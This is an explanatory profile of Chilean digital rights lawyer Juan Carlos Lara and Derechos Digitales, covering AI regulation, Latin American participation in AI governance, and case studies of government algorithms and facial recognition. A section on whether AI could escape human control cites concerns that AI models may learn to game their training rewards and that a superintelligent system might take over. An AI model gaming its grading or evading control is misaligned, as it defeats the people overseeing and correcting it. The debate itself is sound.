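# Juan Carlos Lara on AI regulation and digital rights in Latin America

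## Who is Juan Carlos Lara, and what does Derechos Digitales do?

Juan Carlos Lara is a Chilean lawyer and co-executive director of Derechos Digitales ("Digital Rights"), a non-profit organisation that has worked since 2005 on human rights in digital environments across Latin America. He signs his work as J. Carlos Lara or J. Carlos Lara Gálvez. Much of his recent public work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially where governments use it on their own citizens, such as software that helps an agency allocate benefits or cameras that recognise faces in the street. He and the organisation want binding rules based on human rights, and they want Latin Americans to help write them.

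### Career

Lara studied law at the University of Chile and earned a master's at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Derechos Digitales' team page, *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*. In August 2026, the page still listed him as co-executive director. An older biography, Necessary and Proportionate's *J. Carlos Lara*, written for a campaign on the limits of state surveillance, lists two earlier jobs without dates. He was a research assistant at the University of Chile's Centre of Studies in Information Law, and he advised public and private clients on intellectual property.

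By 2014 Lara was director of content ("director de contenidos") at Derechos Digitales. That year he and two of the organisation's researchers, Manuel Martínez and Pablo Viollier, published *Hacia una regulación de los delitos informáticos*, a study of how prosecutors used Law 19.223, Chile's 1993 computer crime statute. Very few cases under the law reached a judge, but those that did ended in conviction far more often than other prosecutions. The three wrote that the law might be deterring offenders and suit its purpose, or that prosecutors might be using it only where a conviction came easily. They concluded that the statistics alone could not show which explanation was right, and asked for research among the people who apply the law before Congress rewrote it.

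By 2016 Lara was coordinating research and public policy. *J. Carlos Lara*, his speaker page for the Berlin digital conference re:publica that year, listed him as "Research & Policy Manager". In April 2021 his byline in a magazine from the Latin American information agency ALAI (2021) gave his title as director of research and public policy.

He was promoted later that year. Derechos Digitales' *The Start of a New Cycle* announced that María Paz Canales would step down as executive director after four years and that Lara and Jamila Venturini, a Brazilian journalist and researcher, would lead the organisation together from 1 September. The announcement omits the year, but only 2021 fits, because Canales had held the post since 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *María Paz Canales Loebel*, and Lara still had his old title in April 2021. The board wanted the new directors to deepen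 the regional work and widen the debate on technology policy "from a Latin American perspective".

### From free software to AI

*The challenge of building the future of human rights* (2025), Derechos Digitales' anniversary column, traces the organisation's origins to a belief that technology would open culture, science and public speech to people who had been shut out of them. The earliest text on its website, from May 2005, endorses free software, which anyone may use, study and change. In the same month its founder, Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela, argued that intellectual property acted as a "gag" on free expression. The organisation also adapted Creative Commons licences for Chile, which let authors permit others to copy and share their work on stated conditions.

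In their much darker 2021 article for ALAI, Venturini and Lara described two decades in which governments had used technology policy mainly for control. States had tightened copyright law, often because trade agreements required it. Chile and Uruguay lengthened the term of protection, while Mexico and Peru made it easier to remove content. After the 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies, Latin Americans began to ask what their own governments were doing. Venturini and Lara pointed to spyware purchases and to devices in Colombia and Mexico that capture mobile phone signals.

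They saw AI as a continuation of this history. Governments were importing biometric and automated systems under contracts that the public could barely see, giving companies access to sensitive data, and using opaque algorithms to decide who received social benefits, health care, schooling or work. They called for investment in local technology, grounded in human rights and open to communities that states had long marginalised, but not yet for an AI law.

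The two directors gave a similar account in a 2025 anniversary interview with the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network to which Derechos Digitales belongs. They recalled that in 2005 people reached the internet mostly from desktop computers, and the organisation concentrated on universal access and open licences. They said privacy and corporate accountability had since become higher priorities because a handful of companies had come to dominate the services through which people create and find content, and governments had put the technology to questionable uses. The anniversary column gives another reason for the change, which is that digital systems now affect people even when they are offline, because hospitals, schools and courts depend on them.

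These are all retrospective accounts by people with an interest in telling a coherent story, but the organisation's work supports them fairly well. Lara was writing about computer crime in 2014 and online criminal investigations in 2015, and the organisation started its case studies of government AI in 2019. It has also kept its older causes. It still promotes free software, and in 2025 it ran a campaign for the Fediverse, a group of social networks that no single company controls.

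### How the organisation works

Derechos Digitales has a small staff of seventeen, according to its team page, including Lara and a mix of lawyers, sociologists, journalists and engineers, among others. They do both research and advocacy, and the research is openly meant to change policy. According to the organization's *Annual Report 2024*, its longest-running AI project consists of ten case studies of how Latin American governments use AI in areas such as employment, education and security. It published four of them in 2024, along with a regional comparison.

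*Anual Report 2025* (Wahnish, 2026) shows how the staff use such findings. They made submissions to United Nations experts on AI in the courts and on AI-assisted surveillance of protest. They spoke at a public hearing of Colombia's Congress on digital gender-based violence and at a session of Chile's Congress on deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, audio or video. They also published a comparison of Latin American and European AI "sandboxes", which let developers test products under a regulator's supervision. In addition, they write columns, run public campaigns and train activists in digital security.

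For its court work that year, Derechos Digitales submitted an amicus curiae brief, an opinion offered to judges by someone outside the case, to Ecuador's Constitutional Court. Others had challenged a new intelligence law there, and Derechos Digitales argued that the law endangered privacy and data protection. The organisation also sends comments to the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by the social media company Meta about what users may post. In one case the Board reversed the removal of a poem critical of Argentina's government. In another it ordered Meta to take down a post that incited violence against an activist in Peru.

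It is hard to tell how much of this was the organisation's own achievement. In their signed remarks in the same report, Lara and Venturini wrote that they had managed to influence the Board. Wahnish records that the Board considered the submission on the poem, which the organisation had made jointly with another group, but the Board might have reached the same decision without it. The directors were more guarded about the United Nations' twenty-year review of its World Summit on the Information Society. The final text continued the Internet Governance Forum and kept a role for civil society and companies alongside governments, as they had asked, but it dropped many of the most ambitious proposals.

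Derechos Digitales also makes grants. Its Rapid Response Fund gives small grants to groups and activists facing digital emergencies. In 2025 the fund received 77 applications and supported 16, in ten countries, with a little over $90,000 in total. A second fund, for longer projects, received 118 applications and supported nine.

### Who pays for it

Philanthropic foundations, international cooperation agencies and other civil society groups fund Derechos Digitales, and external auditors check its spending, according to the organisation's *How We Are Funded*. Its revenue fell by 13 per cent, from about 1.19 billion Chilean pesos in 2024 to about 1.03 billion (roughly a million US dollars) in 2025.

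The Derechos Digitales report for 2024 lists seven donors: the Ford Foundation, the Mott Foundation, the Tides Foundation, the New Venture Fund, Internews, Omidyar Network and Canada's International Development Research Centre. None supplied more than 23 per cent of that year's revenue, so the organisation does not depend on a single donor. But it relies on North American funding, since six of the seven are from the United States and the other is Canadian. This is awkward for a group that wants Latin America to have more say over technology, though it is common among non-profits in the region.

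The Ford Foundation's current grant to Derechos Digitales, *Core support for the Rapid Response Fund for Digital Rights*, provides $350,000 for 2025 and 2026. Ford and the Open Society Foundations were already funding the Rapid Response Fund when Derechos Digitales published *Rapid Response Fund 2021 milestones*. The Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* grant provides $200,000 over 2026 and 2027 for monitoring surveillance, training civil society groups and "advancing rights-based policy standards". Derechos Digitales already supported such standards, and nothing in the grant suggests that Mott dictated that position. Still, the organisation's reports are best read as the work of an advocate with a declared aim.

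### Whose opinion is it?

Lara rarely publishes alone, so much of what looks like his opinion is shared or institutional. The safest evidence of his own views is a text with only his name on it or a recording of him speaking. In his January 2015 column for Digital Rights LAC, for example, he considered whether Latin America's rules of criminal procedure were ready for investigations that reach into people's private communications online. In a 2025 interview with El Hilo, a podcast from the producers of Radio Ambulante, he discussed predictive policing and facial recognition cameras in Chile. The annual report's short description of that episode, including its call for "robust regulations", comes from a communications officer, not Lara.

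Lara's co-signed work is weaker evidence of his individual views, because readers can't tell which sentences are his. This work includes the 2014 study, the 2021 article with Venturini, and a policy paper on Chile's internet (Lara Gálvez, Vera Hott and Viollier Bonvin, in *Estado de Internet en Chile*). He presumably stands by what these texts argue. The same limit applies to the APC interview, where every answer comes from both directors, and to the remarks he and Venturini sign at the front of the annual reports. For the texts he shares with Venturini, "Lara and Venturini argue" is more accurate than "Lara argues", which slightly overstates what can be attributed to him alone.

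Supervising one of the organisation's reports is a different job from writing it, so the credits page matters. *Latin America in a Glimpse* (Venturini, Lara and colleagues, 2025) credits Venturini with general supervision and names four writers, including Lara. Catalina Balla supervised the annual report for 2025 and Gastón Wahnish alone wrote it, so only the signed remarks in it belong to the directors. When Lara is credited only as a report's supervisor, he has taken responsibility for its publication, which is good evidence that he broadly agrees with it but poor evidence of his exact views. An unsigned column, such as the anniversary text, expresses the organisation's position.

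Lara's name is easily confused with that of his colleague Paloma Lara Castro, a lawyer from Paraguay who is the organisation's public policy director and often speaks for it on AI and human rights. APC quoted her, for example, warning about "laws that prioritise punitive measures instead of balancing rights". He may well agree with her, but her statements are not evidence of his views.

### The vocabulary of AI regulation

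People on all sides of the debate talk about "responsible" or "ethical" AI, but they can differ widely on what those terms require a company or a government to do.

*Rights-based regulation* means binding rules that are based on people's existing human rights and give them remedies when an AI system violates those rights. Suppose a city uses software to assign school places, and the software rejects a girl because of her neighbourhood. Under rights-based rules, her parents could demand the reasons, have an official review the case, and sue the city for discrimination.

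*Ethics principles* are voluntary commitments to values such as fairness or transparency that no court or regulator enforces. For example, a delivery company might promise on its website that its app will treat couriers fairly. If a courier suddenly stops receiving orders, the promise by itself gives her no way to make the company keep it.

*Risk-based regulation* sorts AI uses by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which places almost no duties on spam filters but requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to document how the product works and make sure that people can oversee it. Lawmakers can combine this approach with individual rights. The two differ mainly in that a risk-based approach starts with how dangerous a type of system is, while a rights-based approach starts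 with who could be wronged and what that person can do about it. In their remarks for 2024, Lara and Venturini wrote of digital technologies in general that "it is not just a matter of managing their risks", since the technologies ought to serve people in the first place.

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself. This includes decisions made by profiling, which means predicting from data how someone will behave. For example, a shopper applies for credit to buy a washing machine, and a program refuses her within seconds because customers with similar habits failed to repay. If a clerk signs off on every refusal without looking at the file, the decision is still largely automated.

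An *impact assessment* is a written study of whose rights a system could harm and how to prevent that harm, completed before the system goes into use. For example, before a school buys software that flags pupils likely to drop out, school staff would write down which children it might wrongly flag, who would see the results, and how a family could correct a mistake. If they find no good way to prevent the harm, they can still decide not to buy the software.

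## Why does he favour binding rights over voluntary ethics, and who should write the rules?

Lara wants laws that people can use against a company or a ministry, and he looks to human rights law for them. He gives his fullest reasoning in a 2023 chapter about online speech, where he explains what human rights law offers but does not discuss AI ethics principles. The criticism of voluntary ethics comes mainly from other contributors to the same book and from an interview he gave with Venturini.

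### His argument about online speech

Lara is the sole author of the chapter, which appears in Ávila, Costa and colleagues' *Derechos digitales en Iberoamérica* (2023), a volume from the telecommunications company Telefónica and Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation that promotes cooperation with Latin America. The problem he discusses resembles the one that AI raises, since a few private companies run a technology that millions of people depend on, and governments are tempted to abuse it.

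Lara begins by claiming that existing rights cover new technology. He quotes a United Nations expert who wrote in 2011 that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had left room for future inventions, so its protection of free expression also applied to the internet. If the same is true of privacy and equality, people harmed by an AI system already have rights, and legislators need only make them usable.

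Lara then says that a state must respect these rights in its own conduct, protect people from violations by others, and guarantee the conditions for enjoying the rights, including a remedy when they are violated. Suppose a pensions agency hires a company whose software assesses disability claims. The agency must not discriminate, and it must stop the company from discriminating on its behalf. It can't escape responsibility by blaming the company. If the software wrongly rejects a woman's claim, she must be able to turn to a body that can restore her pension.

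Human rights law also limits what governments may do for a good cause. Lara relies on a test from the inter-American human rights system, the commission and court that oversee rights in the Americas. A restriction on speech needs a clear basis in law and a compelling aim that the American Convention on Human Rights allows. It must also be necessary, suited to that aim and strictly proportionate. He describes four cases in 2015 and 2016 in which Brazilian judges ordered WhatsApp blocked because the company had not handed over information for criminal investigations. Investigating crime is a legitimate aim, but blocking a whole messaging service also cuts off people who have nothing to do with the crime.

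Platforms write their own rules and use them to remove kinds of speech that no government could lawfully ban. The most powerful platforms are based in the Global North, and Lara doubts that Latin American states can counter their power alone. He wants these states to act together, guided by the inter-American system, and to use consumer, competition and data protection law as well as free speech law.

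He has since raised similar concerns about AI. In October 2026 he spoke in Chile to legislators from across the Americas at a meeting of ParlAmericas' security network. According to Derechos Digitales, he discussed governments' growing use of AI to process information and find patterns in crime, and the serious implications of this use for fundamental rights. Participants also heard warnings about technology suppliers collecting and analysing personal data on a large scale. The organisation's summary doesn't quote him or list any legal proposals, so it is better evidence of his concerns than of what he wants legislators to do.

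### What voluntary ethics lacks

In the same volume's chapter on AI ethics, Celia Fernández-Aller, Camilla Roveri and Santiago Nardini credit companies with adopting ethics principles before any public administration did. They call Telefónica, the book's co-publisher, a pioneer for adopting its own in 2018. But in the same footnote they report that many experts want enforceable rules and see relying on self-regulation alone as a weakness.

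Lara and Venturini were blunter in their joint interview with APC, where they called for laws to make large technology companies put human rights and democracy above commercial interests. They also wanted the companies to answer to their users rather than their shareholders.

The difference shows when a promise becomes expensive to keep, because a company that breaks a voluntary commitment can apologise and change nothing.

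Ethics and rights overlap a good deal in content, though. *Innovación tecnológica y derechos humanos*, a March 2026 paper from Argentina's University of Palermo, describes UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as an effort to protect and promote human rights. Companies can also adopt ethical principles before a legislature has understood the problem.

Lara favours law over voluntary ethics but leaves some room for self-regulation. He notes that international experts on free expression have seen it as a possible way to deal with abusive speech. He also warns that rigid rules can make online harms worse if they give companies no discretion, and that excessive duties can push platforms into deleting too much. He thinks calls for "smart" regulation, or for rules that governments and companies develop together, need more study.

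### The trouble with borrowed laws

Lara's main example of a poor legal import is the "right to be forgotten". In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could ask a search engine to remove certain results that appear under their names. Lara argues that Latin American countries lacked much of what they needed to apply this right safely, such as legal criteria and a clear procedure for weighing privacy against the public interest. He also sees a political difference, and cites Eduardo Bertoni, a specialist in free expression, who called the right an "insult" to Latin American history. In a region that has lived through dictatorships, for example, a retired officer might use it to hide reports that he had tortured prisoners.

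His examples from copyright show that a country can adapt a foreign model instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Under the United States' Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a private complaint is enough to start the removal process. Chile changed its law in 2010 because of a trade agreement with the United States, but it required a court order instead. That safeguard matters because governments and their allies have used private complaints to silence critics. In Ecuador, a Spanish firm acting for the government invoked the US law to demand that a press freedom group's internet providers take down material. In Nicaragua, YouTube closed the accounts of two news channels in 2020 after copyright complaints from companies owned by the ruling family.

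Lara finished the chapter in December 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act, so he does not assess that law in it. His examples suggest that if a Latin American country copied the Act, he would probably ask whether the country had institutions able to apply it and what an abusive government could do with it.

### Broad rights, slow courts and poor regulators

Human rights are written in general terms, but engineers need specific instructions. A right to equality doesn't specify how much more often a system may wrongly flag poor applicants than rich ones. Lara's chapter contains a similar difficulty. Countries that share regional standards on incitement to hatred have passed very different laws, and he considers it an open question whether the American Convention permits any automatic filtering of content.

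Some critics go further, according to Smart (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School. They argue that existing human rights are no longer enough, because digital surveillance intrudes on how people come to know things, and they want a new generation of rights to protect people "both as knowers and as subjects of data". Smart contrasts this with the position of the UN General Assembly, which treats existing human rights law as a common basis for dealing with AI. Lara's chapter is closer to the General Assembly's position. The vagueness of broad rights is a problem, but governments can reduce it by writing detailed standards under them, as they already do for food safety and building design.

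Slow courts are a harder problem. Mexico changed its copyright law in July 2020, and the country's human rights commission challenged the change as a threat to free expression. The case was still pending when Lara wrote about it. A government could replace its AI system more than once in that time. Many people never sue, because they can't afford a lawyer or don't know that software helped make the decision. Court remedies are therefore not enough, and a rights-based law also needs impact assessments and inspections that start before anyone is hurt.

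Lara's approach also relies on governments to enforce rights that they often violate themselves. He acknowledges this, writing that attempts to regulate online speech in Latin America seem aimed more at controlling public debate than at protecting people. Venezuela's 2017 law against hatred, for example, allows prison sentences and orders to remove content. A press freedom group counted 18 cases against news outlets and media workers under that law between 2018 and 2021. The headline of Rizzo (2026), in *Regulación de la IA en América Latina*, raises a similar concern about AI, listing both criminal penalties and corporate pressure as threats to human rights. Because a binding law can still be a bad one, Lara's argument depends heavily on the limits that human rights law places on the state.

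Others would prefer lighter rules, or would wait. In *Gobernanza tecnológica adaptable*, Sanchez Rojas draws on interviews in seven countries in the region to argue for flexible policies that governments can revise as technology changes. The paper comes from LACNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean. Flexibility is attractive in AI because a detailed rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect.

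The cost of copying the EU has become a particular concern in 2026. The AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system to document it, provide for human oversight, manage its risks and keep records of how it runs. A five-person firm in Asunción would have to do much of the same paperwork as a multinational with a legal department. A regulator would need engineers to check the files, and might have to hire them on a civil service salary. If it couldn't hire them, firms would pay for compliance and the public would get little protection. The Act eases the burden somewhat, for instance by letting small companies use simplified documentation.

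This is a good argument against importing the whole European system, but a much weaker one against basic duties for governments. A welfare ministry that can afford software to assess claimants can usually afford to tell them it is using it, give reasons and have an official review any mistakes. Waiting also harms the people the software assesses.

Campaigners also suspect that some calls for delay serve the largest companies rather than small ones. IGF's *AI Regulation in Latin America* (2025), a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, drew on the experience of AlSur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights groups for which Lara co-wrote a 2021 report. The session's programme included the question of how to answer calls for deregulation and large technology companies' resistance to rules. The suspicion may often be right, but small firms still face compliance costs, even when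 large companies complain about them too.

### Does Latin America have a say?

Lara's argument for joint regional action leads him to criticise global rule-making. In the APC interview, he and Venturini said that Latin American civil society was a leader in analysing AI and "data colonialism", but that few people saw this because representation in international decision-making remained unequal. They blamed barriers to participation and said that some states and companies were less willing to listen than others. They also rejected the idea that the region mainly consumes technology, pointing to its many local projects.

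The term "data colonialism" compares the collection of personal data with the extraction of silver or rubber. Companies based in rich countries gather data from people elsewhere, build products with it and sell them back, while the profits and important decisions stay abroad. *Derechos humanos y algoritmos* (2026), an article in a Spanish legal journal, links the idea to indigenous peoples, treating control over data as part of their territorial rights. The comparison describes who has bargaining power better than it describes extraction, since copying data doesn't use it up as mining uses up silver.

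The 2025 AI summit in Paris gives the complaint some support. In *AI Action Summit*, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC describes Latin America as "largely absent" from the event. TEDIC says Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica attended but had little effect on the agenda, while the African Union had a notable presence.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and promised a larger role for the Global South. Venturini and Lara attended and were unimpressed. In their column for Derechos Digitales, *AI Impact Summit* (2026), they recalled hundreds of signs around New Delhi that paired the motto "Welfare for all, happiness of all" with a photograph of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and wondered what "welfare" and "happiness" meant to the organisers. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026), Alanoca and Okolo credit India with a less Western agenda, but report criticism that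 companies had captured the event and that civil society had been physically shut out, despite 600,000 recorded participants.

Most of these accounts come from people who want civil society to have more influence, and influence is hard to measure. But they agree that taking part in discussions may not give it much power over the agenda.

Derechos Digitales has tried to change this partly by developing ideas within the region. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes, 2024) came out of a workshop on "building futures from Latin America". Lara supervised the report with Venturini and helped proofread it, but the text is Mendes's account of the group's discussions. The organisation also uses the region's own institutions. Mantilla and Camacho (2026) wrote its March submission to a consultation by the Inter-American Commission's special rapporteur for freedom of expression.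 They drew on Derechos Digitales's case studies of government AI and described effects on decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and child protection.

Lara's colleagues have spoken for the organisation at UN consultations on AI. According to Derechos Digitales (2024), Venturini delivered its comments on 21 May 2024 to the Latin American consultation of the UN's advisory body on AI. Paloma Lara Castro spoke on 18 March 2026 at a consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum.

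Lara Castro (2026), in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argued that people from the Global South must be able to shape agendas and outcomes, rather than attend "only for representational purposes". She asked the UN to consider venues outside New York because US migration policy could keep participants away. She also wanted the Dialogue to turn repeated calls for bans and moratoria into practical steps. Her examples were facial recognition at protests and data centre expansion, which she said campaigners wanted to pause until companies disclosed its effects on human rights and the environment.

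Four months later, the AI summit in Geneva had a much more general aim. El Siglo's *La cumbre de la IA busca que beneficie a toda la humanidad* (2026) reported that the summit's goal was to make the technology benefit all of humanity and not only select groups. That goal does not commit any government to a ban or a moratorium, and it is unclear whether the meeting brought either closer.

Better representation would not necessarily produce stronger rights. A Latin American government that watches protesters with AI might use its new influence to argue for weaker rules. This is presumably why the organisation asks for seats for civil society as well as states.

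### Is the all-powerful machine a myth?

On 2 October 2026 Derechos Digitales joined a different debate, about whether AI could escape human control, by publishing *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito*. It carries Nicole Solano Chavarría's name, not Lara's, and he may not share all of its views.

Solano Chavarría argues that AI companies have moved from promising salvation to warning of apocalypse, but that both stories present the technology as having a will of its own and a future that nobody can change. She thinks this image of an all-powerful machine helps companies attract investment, avoid responsibility and influence regulation. AI is the product of human decisions, she writes, so people should ask who is behind it and whose interests it serves. She wants democratic rules that deal with the harm AI is already doing.

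Some prominent researchers believe the danger is real. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has publicly put a substantial probability on an AI takeover. One of his worries is that AI models may learn to game the grading, because training rewards them for scoring well rather than for helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has warned that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system.

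Solano Chavarría is right that companies can profit from making their products sound powerful. But a warning can be useful to a company and also be true, and some of the people giving it have little to gain. One of the articles she links to is about a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, because he believed AI could kill people on a huge scale before 2030. Christiano's concern is about what companies choose to reward in training, which is a human decision of the kind Solano Chavarría wants the public to examine. It doesn't depend on machines having a will of their own or on the future being inevitable.

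The disagreement affects what kind of law each side needs. A court can restore a pension that software wrongly cancelled, but it couldn't offer a remedy after an AI takeover. Rules against takeover would have to work in advance, for example by stopping companies from training or releasing systems they can't control. Human rights law can support such rules, since states have a duty to protect life, and Lara Castro has already asked the UN to act on moratoria for other uses of AI. Lara's opinion on takeover is unclear. He doesn't address it in the 2023 chapter or the APC interview, and the summary of his ParlAmericas talk mentions only risks from governments and their suppliers.

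## What have government algorithms and facial recognition in Latin America shown?

Lara's case for binding rules depends on the claim that governments in the region already use AI in ways that can harm people. Much of Derechos Digitales' evidence comes from its ten case studies, most of which deal with *public-sector algorithms*, systems that government bodies use to score, rank, select or identify people. The organisation has also helped count the region's facial recognition systems.

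### Ten studies in seven countries

Lara coordinated the programme with Venturini and Patricio Velasco, according to the credits in Valderrama's *The Child Alert System* (2021), which examines a Chilean system for scoring children. He wrote none of the ten studies. Mantilla and Camacho list them all, along with the researchers who wrote them.

| Country | System | Purpose | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
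| Argentina | Boti | Answers Buenos Aires residents' questions on WhatsApp | Ferreyra |
| Brazil | National Employment System (SINE) | Matches unemployed people to vacancies | Bruno, Cardoso and Faltay |
| Brazil | Emergency Aid | Selects recipients of a pandemic benefit | Tavares, Fonteles, Simão and Valente |
| Chile | Alerta Niñez | Scores children's risk of harm | Valderrama |
| Chile | Urban crime prediction system | Directs police patrols | Buschman |
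| Colombia | PretorIA | Labels court judgments by subject | Saavedra and Upegui |
| Colombia | Fiscal Watson | Links similar criminal complaints | Palacios, Forero and Labarthe |
| Mexico | SATPE | Flags pupils in Guanajuato who may leave school | Ricaurte and Nájera |
| Paraguay | EmpleaPY | Checks job seekers' profiles against vacancies | Sequera and Cuevas |
| Uruguay | CoronavirusUY | Tracked symptoms and contacts during the pandemic | Yael |

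Velasco Fuentes and Venturini (2021), in *Decisiones automatizadas en la función pública en América Latina*, describe how the organisation carried out the first four studies, on SINE, Alerta Niñez, PretorIA and CoronavirusUY. It chose systems that were central to a public policy and aimed to cover a range of subjects. Researchers living in each country followed a common outline covering the law, the data, the design and how officials had decided to adopt the system. They worked in the second half of 2020, when the pandemic made fieldwork difficult, so they relied mainly on public documents, academic work, press reports and freedom of information requests.

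This is a reasonable way to find out how a system works, but a few hand-picked cases can't show how often government algorithms go wrong. The researchers also depended on what agencies chose to release. In comments published by the US digital rights group EFF, Venturini wrote that some governments did not even meet their own requirements on access to public information.

### How Chile scored its children

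Sebastián Piñera promised an early-warning system for children in his programme for the 2018–2022 presidential term. In 2018 the social development ministry awarded the 159-million-peso contract (about $231,000) to the only bidder, a joint venture between Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology. The project's leader, Rhema Vaithianathan, had already built a similar tool for a county in Pennsylvania. The ministry judged the bid mostly on experience and set no ethical criteria, leaving the bidder to identify the ethical problems. Valderrama argues that the state needs minimum rules here, not just optional guidelines, and cites a 2020 text by Lara in support.

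The designers assembled 280 variables about each child. They took 75 from SENAME, then the national child protection service, and 57 from education records. Others described the family's finances, risks during the mother's pregnancy, and crime and poverty within 300 metres and one kilometre of the home. The records had large gaps, and about two-thirds of the children had no local crime data. The designers filled the gaps with zeros and added markers showing which sources were missing.

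They then took the records of 3.9 million children who were under 16 in June 2016. They used two-thirds of the records to look for patterns that came before contact with SENAME in the following two years, and tested the results on the remaining third. The kind of contact the model predicted best was a child's separation from the family. The prototype used LASSO regression, a statistical method that gives each variable a weight and drops those that add little. The weighted variables produce the child's risk score.

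The best test result was for 14- and 15-year-olds. The highest-scoring 5 per cent included 77.5 per cent of those the authorities later separated from their families, but only 25.2 per cent of those who died. The designers didn't report how many high-scoring children never needed protection. Five per cent of 3.9 million is nearly 200,000 children, and Valderrama concluded that there would be many false alarms.

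A deeper problem is that the model's target, separation, records what the state did, which is only a rough guide to what a child suffered. Poor families use more public services and leave more records, while a child abused in a wealthy home may leave almost none. The designers acknowledged that the model was better at finding at-risk children who were poorer. They thought this less troubling than bias in, say, a parole decision, because a high score led only to an offer of voluntary help. Valderrama feared that extra visits to poor neighbourhoods would produce extra alerts and then more visits. This was still only a risk, because the ministry had not fed local workers' alerts into the model.

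In the pilot, the coordinator of a local children's office received a list of children ranked by score and divided it among case managers. Each manager had ten working days to make three attempts to contact a family. If the family agreed to take part, the manager visited the home, assessed the family on a standard scale and drew up a support plan lasting up to four months.

Staff could depart from the ranking, and later official documents presented the score as one input among several. The score was still the main way into the programme. In November 2020 it accounted for 56.8 per cent of the children receiving help. An early-childhood programme had flagged another 32 per cent, and local professionals had flagged the remaining 11.2 per cent.

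The system had already scored a child by the time the mother could refuse the visit. The consent form allowed the ministry to use any data it needed for "targeting" services, without mentioning a prediction or a score. Valderrama found no procedure for compensating families whom the system had wrongly flagged. Families also had no clear way to challenge the score.

Key officials refused Valderrama's requests for interviews, and some said it was hard to release details of a pilot. The ministry withheld data on how the model performed in use and a breakdown of flagged children by age, sex and income. Valderrama could not find out which version the ministry had adopted, what outcome that version predicted or what score counted as high risk. He learned that a Spanish consultancy had been hired to audit the system for bias, but not what it found. Even so, he thought combining predictions with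 human judgement might be worth trying if the ministry first published full documentation.

Derechos Digitales had some connection to the project, as the designers had interviewed two people from the organisation as experts. One of them, Velasco, later helped coordinate the research.

The local offices had no legal basis when Valderrama wrote. Decrees from 2022 and 2023 now regulate them, according to Chile's official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2026). The government's children's department, the Subsecretaría de la Niñez (2026), reports a further expansion in 2025. It is unclear whether the offices still use the predictive score. In August 2024 Chile's Transparency Council recommended that public bodies publish how their automated systems work, but according to Mantilla and Camacho, it has not monitored whether they do.

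### A benefit and a court's search tool

Brazil's Emergency Aid affected people's lives more directly, because a state technology company cross-checked government databases to decide who would be paid, with no human supervision. Mantilla and Camacho credit the system with speed. More than 22 million people registered within a day of the app's launch in April 2020, payments began the day after that, and the programme eventually reached 67.8 million people.

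But a street vendor whose record still listed an old job could lose the money she needed for food, and she could challenge the decision only in court. The programme also required confirmation by text message or other electronic means, which shut out some Indigenous and other rural communities with poor mobile coverage. Brazil ended the payments in 2021, so the system's faults now matter mainly as a warning for the next emergency.

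PretorIA is a much milder case. Colombians file hundreds of thousands of petitions a year to protect their fundamental rights, and the Constitutional Court picks some of the resulting judgments for review. The software labels the judgments by subject and summarises them, but it cannot decide a case. In a 2021 study, researchers found no likely harm to privacy and complained mainly that the court had explained too little about the software. Mantilla and Camacho described PretorIA in the present tense in March 2026, but they relied on that study and gave no newer information about its use.

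The comparison supports basing rules on how a system can affect people. Appealing PretorIA's labels would achieve little, but appealing an Emergency Aid decision could have helped someone afford food.

### How a camera picks out a face

*Remote biometric identification* means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Venturini and Garay write in *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* that every facial recognition system needs something to capture images, software to analyse them and a database of known faces.

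A camera in a station films the crowd, and facial recognition software finds each face and turns its features into a string of numbers. It then calculates how similar those numbers are to the ones stored for each wanted person. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system alerts the police. A lower threshold catches more fugitives but also flags more innocent people.

Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station in a day and 20 of them are on the wanted list. The system recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people, which is 18. It wrongly matches only one in every 1,000 of the other 99,980, which is about 100 innocent people. The police receive about 118 alerts, and about 85 per cent of them are wrong.

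This happens because innocent people vastly outnumber fugitives. Better software, with an error rate of one in 10,000, would cut the false alerts to about ten and make most alerts correct. But false alerts would rise again if the city added more stations.

Early tests produced results like those in the example. Garay (2019) reports false positive rates of 96 per cent in trials by London's Metropolitan Police and 90 per cent when Chile's investigative police tested software used by Mall Plaza, a chain of shopping centres. These figures probably describe the share of the software's alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it flagged. Software has also improved since these tests. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), an article on the Brazilian news site O Jacaré, reports a study's finding that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial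 recognition in Brazil involved the wrong person. It also cites international research in which some systems made 10 to 100 times more errors with Black, Indigenous and Asian faces than with white ones.

Accurate software would not prevent every mistake. In 2019, police in Buenos Aires arrested Guillermo Ibarrola and held him for six days after the city's facial recognition system linked him to a robbery in Bahía Blanca, where he had never been. The real suspect had the same name, according to *Reconocimiento facial*, an article in the newspaper Clarín (Brodersen, 2025). This suggests that the error may have been in the police records. If so, even a perfect face match would have led officers to the wrong man.

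### Counting the systems

In April and May 2021, members of the AlSur consortium looked for facial recognition in public policies across nine countries. They filled in a standard form for each system, using information requests, interviews, online searches and advice from local activists and journalists. Venturini and Vladimir Garay wrote up the results for Derechos Digitales. Lara is not among the people credited.

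Of the 38 systems Venturini and Garay counted, 22 were active, eight were being introduced, three were pilots and five had stopped. Thirty were for public security. Only 14 had any stated legal basis, and most of those laws concerned something else, such as ordinary video cameras. No government had fully studied the effects on privacy or human rights, though Buenos Aires said it had run tests to reduce errors.

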